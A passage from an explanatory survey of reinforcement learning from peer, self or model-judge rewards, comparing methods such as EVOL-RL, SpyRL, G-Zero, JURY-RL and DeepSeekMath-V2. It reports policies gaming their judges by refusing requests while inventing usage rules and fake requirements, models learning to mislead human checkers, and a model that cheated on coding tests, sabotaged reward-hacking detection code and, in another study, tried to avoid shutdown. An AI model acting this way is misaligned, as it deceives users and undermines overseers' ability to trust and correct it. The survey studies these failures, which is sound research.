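TTRL raised pass@1 on all four but never improved pass@16. A model trained with TTRL on AIME 2024 itself scored 16.7% on that test at both pass@1 and pass@16. It had settled so firmly on its answers that 15 more attempts added nothing. With EVOL-RL, the scores were 20.6% at pass@1 and 40.9% at pass@16. Across all combinations of model, training set and benchmark, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points at pass@1 and 11.8 at pass@16. These averages include GPQA-Diamond, where guessing makes pass@16 uninformative, but the pattern is just as clear on the mathematics benchmarks.

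The extra variety included correct answers. Among questions where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct sample fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 with TTRL, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. So under EVOL-RL, a better judge than majority vote could have picked a correct answer for a larger share of these questions.

Like the exploration bonuses that Hwang and Hwang studied, EVOL-RL can keep correct answers available but can't identify them. In Zhou, Liang and colleagues' theory, a small reward for variety leads the model to keep every correct approach, but the theory assumes that the training program can already identify correct answers.

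These results also don't establish that EVOL-RL created new abilities. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@16 of 15%, and raising its success rate to 10% brings that to 81%. Pass@16 can therefore improve a lot through sharpening alone, and a proper test would need hundreds of samples per problem. EVOL-RL's ingredients also helped when the model trained with correct answers, raising pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points over ordinary GRPO, so a comparison between votes and an answer key should use the same ingredients for both.

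### Controls for a convincing claim

A claim that peer judgement has taught a model to reason better should include:

- **A strong starting score**, with a good prompt, enough room to finish and lenient marking of the answer's format.
- **A random-reward run** with the same questions and amount of training, repeated several times and reported as an average.
- **New questions and several model families.** Game training needs this check too, since its transfer to mathematics was largest in raw base models.
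- **Pass@k up to large values of k**, with counts of the problems gained and lost, and a check of the reasoning behind rare successes.
- **An answer-key run** with the same extra techniques and computing power.
- **A separate measure of the reward's accuracy.** Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the feedback and the training problems separately from the model's ability, because a model can improve for a while even as its judge gets worse.

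## Can peer judgement be trusted on tasks with no checkable answer?

Peer judgement would be most useful for tasks that no program can mark, such as writing a story, giving advice or planning research, but nearly all the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Without an answer key, researchers usually use another model to measure whether the policy improved, and that model may share the weaknesses of the model that supplied the reward.

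Some of the earlier methods don't work on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing stories. A majority vote needs answers that match exactly, and two good stories won't. For the same reason, a judge can't guard against error by writing its own story first and comparing the two. Researchers also can't stop training when performance peaks if they have no way to measure performance.

A model learns whatever raises its reward, so it should exploit a judge of essays as readily as a judge of arithmetic, but with essays there is no answer key to show where the judge is wrong. Critics may also help less, because objections to an essay are more often matters of opinion than objections to a sum. The main experiments with debate as a training reward used questions with known answers, so its value on open-ended tasks is unknown.

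How far peer judgement can be trusted depends on the task. If a story is meant to please readers, a policy that learns to please a representative group of them has learned the task. Medical advice and research plans can be wrong even when nobody can tell at the time, so a policy could satisfy every judge with a wrong answer.

### Judges that reason before they score

Giving a judge time to reason might make it harder to fool. At Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on a broad mix of user requests:

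1. A large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. It served as the "gold-standard" judge.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Ordinary judges gave a score at once. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores.
3. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.
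4. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

With the ordinary judges, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward of 9, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast.

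When the researchers read the outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it was refusing to do the work, which casts doubt on the apparent success of reasoning judges in those results. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy generated a refusal citing platform rules against writing text, followed by a marker announcing the end of the response. After the marker, it generated praise for the refusal and a made-up rule against exactly this request. The gold-standard judge gave the response 9 out of 9. All of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

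The researchers had already warned the gold-standard judge about such tricks in its instructions, because they had seen similar ones in earlier tests. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on existing responses was a poor guide to what happened in training. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

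| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Did policies also end with high gold-standard scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate score with a rubric | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

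The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement appeared to succeed. Both judges that appeared to succeed had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at length. They probably picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool gpt-oss-120b. The ordinary judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so the hacking showed up in its scores. A judge that copies the evaluator more closely can therefore make reward hacking harder to detect.

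The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to add fake requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on this benchmark, so not every policy learns tricks that work so widely.

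Two strong judges from outside the training loop both gave these refusals high marks, whereas grading against an answer key, as in mathematics, would have given every one a zero. People discovered the problem only by reading the responses. Reading a sample takes little effort and catches anything this blatant, but it could easily miss subtler tricks.

### Turning a writing task into a hidden-role game

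If nobody can check the quality of a story, perhaps a program can check something closely related to it. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SpyRL, based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five copies of one model get the same task, such as summarising a report. Four of them, the civilians, see the whole report, while the fifth, the spy, sees a copy with 20% blanked out. The players read each other's summaries and vote on who the spy is.

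The program assigned the spy's role, so it knows who voted correctly. Each voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' reward depends on the votes. If the spy gets m_u votes, civilian j gets m_j, and the n civilians get m̄ on average, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n}(m_u - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

where β and λ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two. Then m̄ is 0.5, the spy earns −2.5, the suspected civilian earns −0.875, and the other three civilians earn 1.125 each. The program then subtracts each role's usual reward, as in SPIRAL, because the spy has the harder job.

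Wang and colleagues call these rewards self-verifiable, but only the voters' rewards are. The suspected civilian lost reward because two peers wrongly voted for it, and no outside check corrected them. The writers train on peer judgement, though the peers have practised on a question with a known answer. That practice gives them a reason to be accurate, which the judges in SAGE and Multi-Agent Evolve lacked, and it shows when they are failing. Training switches from the writers to the voters when the voters' error rate reaches 40%, and back once their accuracy reaches 90%.

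Voters learn to detect missing information. For summaries, this is close to judging quality, because a good summary covers the source. The link is weaker for stories. If the prompt is about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from the future, a civilian could prove that it saw the prompt by mentioning the lighthouse, the keeper and the letter in its first sentence, which is safe but dull. Voters are also instructed to look for shallow stories, weak structure and clichés, which partly makes up for this. The game therefore relies on a written rubric as well as the hidden role.

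The evidence on Qwen3-4B comes from several kinds of scoring:

| Task | How the researchers scored it | Result after SpyRL |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries from five datasets | GPT-4o compares pairs | Beats the untrained model 73.9% of the time |
| Summaries of government reports | Overlap with a reference summary | Rises from 30.2 to 36.7 |
| Stories from WritingPrompts | GPT-4o compares pairs | Beats the untrained model 81.3% of the time |
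| Stories from WritingPrompts | People rank responses blind | Beats the untrained model 80.0% of the time |
| MATH-500 | Answer key | Rises from 68.2% to 79.5% |

The human ranking is the best evidence here that a peer reward improved open-ended writing. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, half of them from WritingPrompts. Their preferences were not used in training, so the policy could not have learned to exploit weaknesses in their judgement. They also agreed with most of GPT-4o's verdicts, so the gains probably didn't come from an empty trick like the invented rules.

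It is less clear that the game caused the improvement. Writers had instructions during training to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, so the model may simply have learned to do this without being told. The model trained without a spy scored only 71.6% on MATH-500, which suggests that the hidden role matters there, but the same comparison for stories would be more useful. The gains in mathematics may also be partly due to a low starting point, since the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 10.3% on AIME 2024 in SpyRL's tests and 36.7% in MARSHAL's.

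In another comparison, the SpyRL model won 48.9% of the time on WritingPrompts against a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores. Roughly matching that model without an outside judge is a good result. But updating writers and voters together lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 53.1%, so the method depends on giving the voters time to catch up. The version trained on mathematics also wrote worse stories than the untrained model, winning only 40.9% of comparisons, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a method will help with writing.

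### Rewarding hints that change the answer

R-Zero's lead author and a partly different team have also moved on to open-ended tasks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use neither a judge nor a vote. A proposer model writes a request together with a short hint, and a generator model answers the request twice, once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the probability of the unassisted answer. If that answer consists of tokens a₁ to a_T, q is the request and h is the hint, then

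$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

If a typical token's probability drops from 50% to 40% once the model has seen the hint, δ is ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The reward also includes penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The generator then trains with DPO to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, so that it learns to produce such answers without one.

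δ measures how surprising the original answer becomes once the hint is added, not whether the hint improves the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the request is hard and the hint supplies something the model lacks, but a bad hint on an easy request can also make it large. For example, if the request is for a resignation email and the hint is to write it as a limerick, the original email becomes very unlikely. Training would then treat the limerick as the better answer, because the method always labels the answer with the hint as better.

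Two features limit the damage. The researchers instruct the proposer to write hints that help, and they train the generator only on pairs in the lower half of the δ range, partly because high values often mean that the hint gave away the answer. They also prove that the method can approach the best possible policy, but only if the data are varied enough and few of the preference labels are wrong. The proof therefore assumes that the hints usually help, which is what an outside check would establish.

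The measured gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from versions of IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. On open-ended chat, which a larger Qwen model judged, the score rose from 24.1% to 27.9% for Llama but fell from 8.9% to 8.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

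Qwen3-8B-Base improved most on AIME 2025, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although over 70% of the training pairs were advice, writing or other tasks outside mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues conclude that habits from open-ended tasks transferred to mathematics. But base models like this one often improve after almost any further training. Removing the δ filter also made little difference after one round, lowering the average from 34.96% to 34.65%. Hints from an untrained proposer would be a good control, since they might produce most of the gain.

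### Models that judge their own research projects

Research projects are a harder test because a single result can take hours and involve many choices. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices. The model does the work, judges it and decides how to organise it.

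In each cycle, the model writes a plan that divides a project among several copies of itself and specifies what each copy must report back. It carries out the plan, compares the result with the best one so far and revises the plan. It then runs the best plan for each project 18 times, ranks the results by comparing them in pairs and learns to imitate the runs that produced the top 15. The training examples omit the plan, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being given one.

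After two cycles, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model's work to the untrained model's in 69.9% of judgements on three new projects. Agreement between the model's own verdicts and theirs also rose, from 73% to 93%. This measure, which Lee and colleagues call accuracy, is only agreement with two other models. Models can agree in favouring poor work, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did when both rated the refusals highly.

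Public benchmarks give a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Before training | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | Model reviewers | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, full research tasks | Model graders with a rubric | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Checks on what the program produces | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench | Known answers and prediction accuracy | 0.473 | 0.482 |
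| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tests | 37.3% | 35.2% |

The two largest relative gains came on benchmarks graded by models. The gain on DSBench was small compared with the variation between runs, the drop on Terminal-Bench was about as large as that variation, and the gain on ScienceAgentBench was somewhat larger than it. This is the pattern one would expect if the model had learned to impress graders, but it isn't proof, because the benchmarks also test different skills.

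Lee and colleagues emphasise that score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the first four benchmarks. On DSBench, the score itself rose by only 2%, so most of the improvement there must have come from shorter outputs, which are useful but don't make the research better.

The method optimizes only weakly against its own judge. For each project, the ranking excludes only three of the 18 runs, and the model imitates the rest instead of training directly on a score. This probably makes hacking less likely than in the study of reasoning judges, where policies trained on a judge's score for 1,200 steps. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about whether the judge would remain reliable under stronger optimization.

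### Can models tell good research from bad?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that can test whether models judge research well before anyone relies on them to reward it. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

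The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers is 77%, which Baig and colleagues calculated by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. This would be a serious weakness in a training judge, because GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt.

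Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on the test, although both were among the top models on general benchmarks for AI agents. General ability doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

Human preferences aren't ground truth about research either. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time after discussion on verdicts they felt strongly about. Some early disagreements came from simple misreadings. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark shows that models disagree with experts, but finding out who was right would require carrying out the proposals.

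Another possible check is to compare models' proposals with what researchers later do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. In blind reviews by experts, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Training on the verdicts of a judge would probably improve presentation first, because a judge can see it immediately.

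### Misleading people, and habits that spread

Human approval alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both with known answers. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

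The models were older and the judges were hurried, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. Zhou found the same mechanism when a model judged itself. It also explains why the human rankings of SpyRL's stories are more trustworthy than they would be if the same people had supplied the reward.

A policy that learns to cheat on one task may start to misbehave on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking,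 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The reward in that experiment came from tests, so outside checks don't remove this danger if the policy can get around them. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. What the model learns about itself therefore seems to matter as well as the cheating. A policy that gradually becomes more persuasive, without ever treating this as cheating, might also be less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

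*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a model judge. The researchers fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader, including poems that exploited the stated marking criteria. After this training, GPT-4.1 preferred less knowledgeable graders, gave some harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. But it had learned by imitating examples the researchers wrote, not by discovering tricks in self-play. The Llama policy that invented usage rules did discover its trick through training, so testing it for the same behaviours would show more directly whether fooling a peer judge leads to wider harm.

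## How much outside checking is enough?

Most experiments so far have externally checked either every answer or none. Some designs fall in between, using a few known answers or checking only the answer that wins a vote. These designs matter in practice because outside checks are often available but take too many resources to run on every answer.

### A few true answers in the evaluator's prompt

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, reward a model according to an evaluator's answers to general questions about its work, such as "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator reads the problem, the whole solution and the final answer, which a program has extracted. The reward depends on the probability that the evaluator's next word is YES. If evaluator j gives probability pⱼₖ to the desired answer to question k, and v and w are weights, the reward is

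$$r = \sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{jk}$$

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions to the GSM8K word problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a run with the answer key. Better formatting probably explains some of the gain, because the evaluator had instructions to mark an answer incorrect if formatting made it impossible to find.

When training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, Danny's food order comes to $15, and he needs to spend $18 to get free delivery. The policy gave the answer 12 before calculating anything, then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators from different developers made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

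Giving the evaluator true answers for 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable. The researchers put the correct number into the evaluator's prompt, before the question "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator still supplied the reward, but on these prompts it only had to compare two numbers. With true answers for 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. The policy never saw the added answers, so it had no obvious way to exploit the evaluator only on prompts without them.

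Surprisingly, 1% of the prompts can outweigh the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may matter too. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right. An evaluator given the true answer might assign YES a probability of 0.99 for the right solutions and 0.001 for the wrong ones. The advantages, which here are the rewards minus their mean, are then about +3.45 and −3.45. Without the true answer, a mistaken evaluator might assign 0.95 to the right solutions and 0.99 to the wrong ones, making the advantages about −0.02 and +0.02. With these made-up numbers, the advantages from one checked prompt are larger than those from 99 unchecked prompts combined.

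If this is the reason, the result may not carry over to ordinary GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn all of these advantages into +1 or −1, and the unchecked prompts would easily outweigh the checked ones.

Other evidence suggests that a small set of labels can help. *TraPO* (2025) uses an answer key for some problems and agreement rewards for the rest, and reports results close to fully supervised training with only 10% of the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the ideal case by ignoring every question on which the majority vote was wrong. This greatly reduced collapse, but finding those questions takes an answer key for the whole set, so in practice developers have to guess which questions most need a label.

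### Votes that need a proof

When nobody has solved the training problems, a proof checker may still be able to confirm an answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use a vote to decide which answer to check. The model answers each question eight times, and the most common answer goes through these steps:

1. A language model translates the question and answer into a formal statement, with up to eight attempts.
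2. A second model checks whether a translation means the same as the original.
3. A third model tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts or rejects each attempt.

If Lean accepts a proof of an answer, every response with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The checking models never read the policy's reasoning, so persuasive writing can't influence them.

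If Lean accepts no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of responses that gave the most common answer. For each remaining response i, let zᵢ be the share of the other remaining responses that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these shares. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \text{ gave the most common answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

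where c is 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards always add up to zero.

On the earlier price question, five responses said "unchanged", two gave the correct answer, "4% lower", and one said "4% higher". Lean can't prove a faithful translation of "unchanged", so the fallback applies. After GRPO's scaling, the advantages are about −0.03 for "unchanged", +1.20 for "4% lower" and −2.26 for "4% higher". The correct answer gets a positive advantage only because it had the second-most votes. The question about primes below 20 had the same split of votes, but the five majority responses were correct. If the pipeline failed to prove their answer, the same rule would give an advantage of +1.20 to the two responses that wrongly counted 1 as a prime.

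Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general skills. The judge in the comparison was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without reference answers. The average scores were:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
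| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof check, zero reward if unproved | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority vote if unproved | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof check, ResZero if unproved (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beat majority voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points and the judge by 1.0 to 2.3, and did about as well as training with the answer key. Its accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose steadily during training, while some other label-free methods collapsed.

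But one comparison in the table casts doubt on the size of these gains. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, the "majority vote if unproved" reward is identical to plain majority voting, because the most common answer earns 1 whether or not Lean accepts a proof. Yet the two rows differ by 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Chen and colleagues conclude from the "majority vote if unproved" row that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but perhaps one run collapsed and the other didn't, or the setups differed in an unreported way. Either way, JURY-RL's lead is smaller than the difference between two runs that should have been equivalent. Its consistency across three models is encouraging, but repeated runs would be much stronger evidence.

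The experiments also show that the policy can reach about the same final accuracy even when the check misses most correct answers. With one attempt at a proof, the pipeline confirmed only about 30% of correct answers, compared with nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Checking the second and third most common answers as well didn't help, mainly because when the most common answer was wrong, usually all eight responses were wrong.

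### Wrong answers with valid proofs

Lean's logic is sound, but a valid proof of a mistranslated question doesn't show that the answer to the original is correct. When Chen and colleagues checked the pipeline's verdicts against the answer key, only 84.5% of the answers it confirmed were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. Most of the pipeline's errors probably came from translation, since about 12% of the translations that the second model approved in a separate test were unfaithful.

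The pipeline may also have confirmed a larger share of the wrong majority answers as the policy improved. Over training on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with a confirmed answer rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, and the share with a correct majority rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If 84.5% of confirmed answers were correct throughout, as the training curves suggest, the pipeline confirmed about 17% of the wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at the end. The policy could have learned answers that suit mistranslated questions, or it could have corrected its other mistakes first.

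These false confirmations did not prevent steady progress. The pipeline's mistakes don't change with the policy's weights, so they may resemble the fixed wrong labels that Rahman and colleagues found Qwen models could tolerate in large numbers.

### Code that adds weight to a vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker check that is easier to apply. Their method, T3RL, modifies the voting in TTRL. For each of 64 responses, a verifier model writes a short Python program that recalculates the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response gets ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes then becomes the label:

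$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if the program agrees} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Liao and colleagues' example, the wrong answer C is more common than the correct answer B. Ordinary voting would make C the label, but the extra votes for checked responses make B the label instead.

The price question shows how much verifier error the vote can tolerate. With ω = 5, the two correct responses get 10 votes in total if the verifier approves both, and the five wrong ones, which all answer "unchanged", get 5. If the verifier also approves one wrong response by mistake, "unchanged" gets 9 votes and still loses, but if it approves two, "unchanged" gets 13 and wins.

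Such mistakes were common in the experiments. Fewer than four in ten of the responses the verifier approved were right, and its overall accuracy was 73% to 75%. These figures, together with the share of right answers it approved, imply that at most about a fifth of all responses were right, so the verifier would have been more accurate if it had rejected everything. It was still useful because it approved right answers a little more than twice as often as wrong ones. This also explains why giving approved responses extra votes was more reliable than discarding all the others.

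T3RL beat TTRL on all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or 1.5 more problems out of 30. A verifier that judged the responses without running any code produced about half of that gain. When the model served as its own verifier and could run code, it reached only 16.7%. For this model, a verifier with skills different from its own seems to have mattered as much as the Python interpreter.

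The effect was much larger on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true at once. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with T3RL, but fell to 48.6% with ordinary voting. A two-person puzzle is easy to translate completely, so Z3 can check the whole answer instead of one calculation.

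### Grading learned from experts

A written proof has no short answer to look up or recalculate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs instead. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score s of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. A verifier model then wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score s′, earning

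$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it described. Experts therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so part of it could reflect the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

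The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof writer, which also had to assess its own work. If the proof scores s, the writer predicts s′, and the meta-verification score for its self-assessment is m, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

A writer that produces a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof is worthless, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This gives the writer an incentive to look for faults before it finishes.

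As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders in the last two rounds of training with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. A proof received the lowest score from any of its analyses if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with that score, and a score of 1 if it confirmed no faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

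Repeated checking works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can't detect the fault at all, extra analyses don't help, and the procedure labels the proof as correct.

Experts, not the system's own verifier, graded the final proofs. They gave the system full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The system had used its own verdicts to choose and revise proofs, so those verdicts must have been quite reliable on these problems. This is the strongest evidence so far that judgement learned from people can remain useful after they stop supplying labels. But it doesn't show how long that would last, because the human-free phase covered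 only two rounds.

A successor, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gave a clearer view of the remaining errors. It trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with largely the same reward, but without the self-assessment part. At the 2026 IMO, the system accepted a proof only if 16 separate verdicts all gave it full marks. Official graders awarded the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

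The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32 points. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, for which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The error was small overall, but using a second set of models didn't reveal it. The verifier could still detect progress on one of these problems. After the contest, it gave a higher score to a new proof, which independent mathematicians awarded 4 of 7 points.

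Requiring unanimous verdicts means rejecting more correct proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a verifier using expert grades and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight of the verifier's checks. If a correct proof had a 95% chance of passing each check independently, it would pass all eight only 66% of the time. A flawed proof with a 50% chance of passing each check would pass all eight just 0.4% of the time. Losing some correct proofs to screen out flawed ones is worthwhile if the model can easily write more.

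### What peers can add to an answer key

Peer judgement can also help when every training question has a known answer. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the policy's own prompt during training and replaced it with a random one at test time. Models trained with an answer key learned to justify whatever number was in the prompt, as did models whose evaluator judged only whether the answer was correct.

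In one example, the question was about a program's downloads over three months. The policy correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366, but then changed the last month's figure to 300 because the prompt falsely said the answer was 540. When the evaluator checked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one, the trained model mostly ignored the false hints and got over 80% of the test questions right.

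*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward for questions about sound recordings. It checks every response against an answer key, and a copy of the model compares the reasoning of different responses while listening to the same recording. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces this critic, but only if it is at least as accurate on a batch of training questions. This condition protects against a general decline, but it tests how well the new critic answers questions rather than how well it judges reasoning. The method scored 76.1% on one audio benchmark, compared with 74.6% for a similar model trained without the critic.

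A peer's criteria can also conflict with the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts added questions about whether a given text supported an answer, accuracy on a test of faithfulness to the text rose from 61.8% to 70.4%. But average accuracy on eight reading datasets fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of one dataset, DROP.

### Costs and blind spots

Once someone has solved the problems, checking answers against a key takes almost no computing time. Proof checking doesn't require solved problems, but it takes much more computing time. In JURY-RL, a training step took about 100 seconds with an answer key. The Lean pipeline added about 200 seconds when all the answers were new, and the judge added about 80 seconds. JURY-RL stores past verdicts, so later steps take less time. The method works only on problems that a model can translate into formal statements. Its translator produced a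 usable statement for 97.1% of problems in one standard collection but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025.

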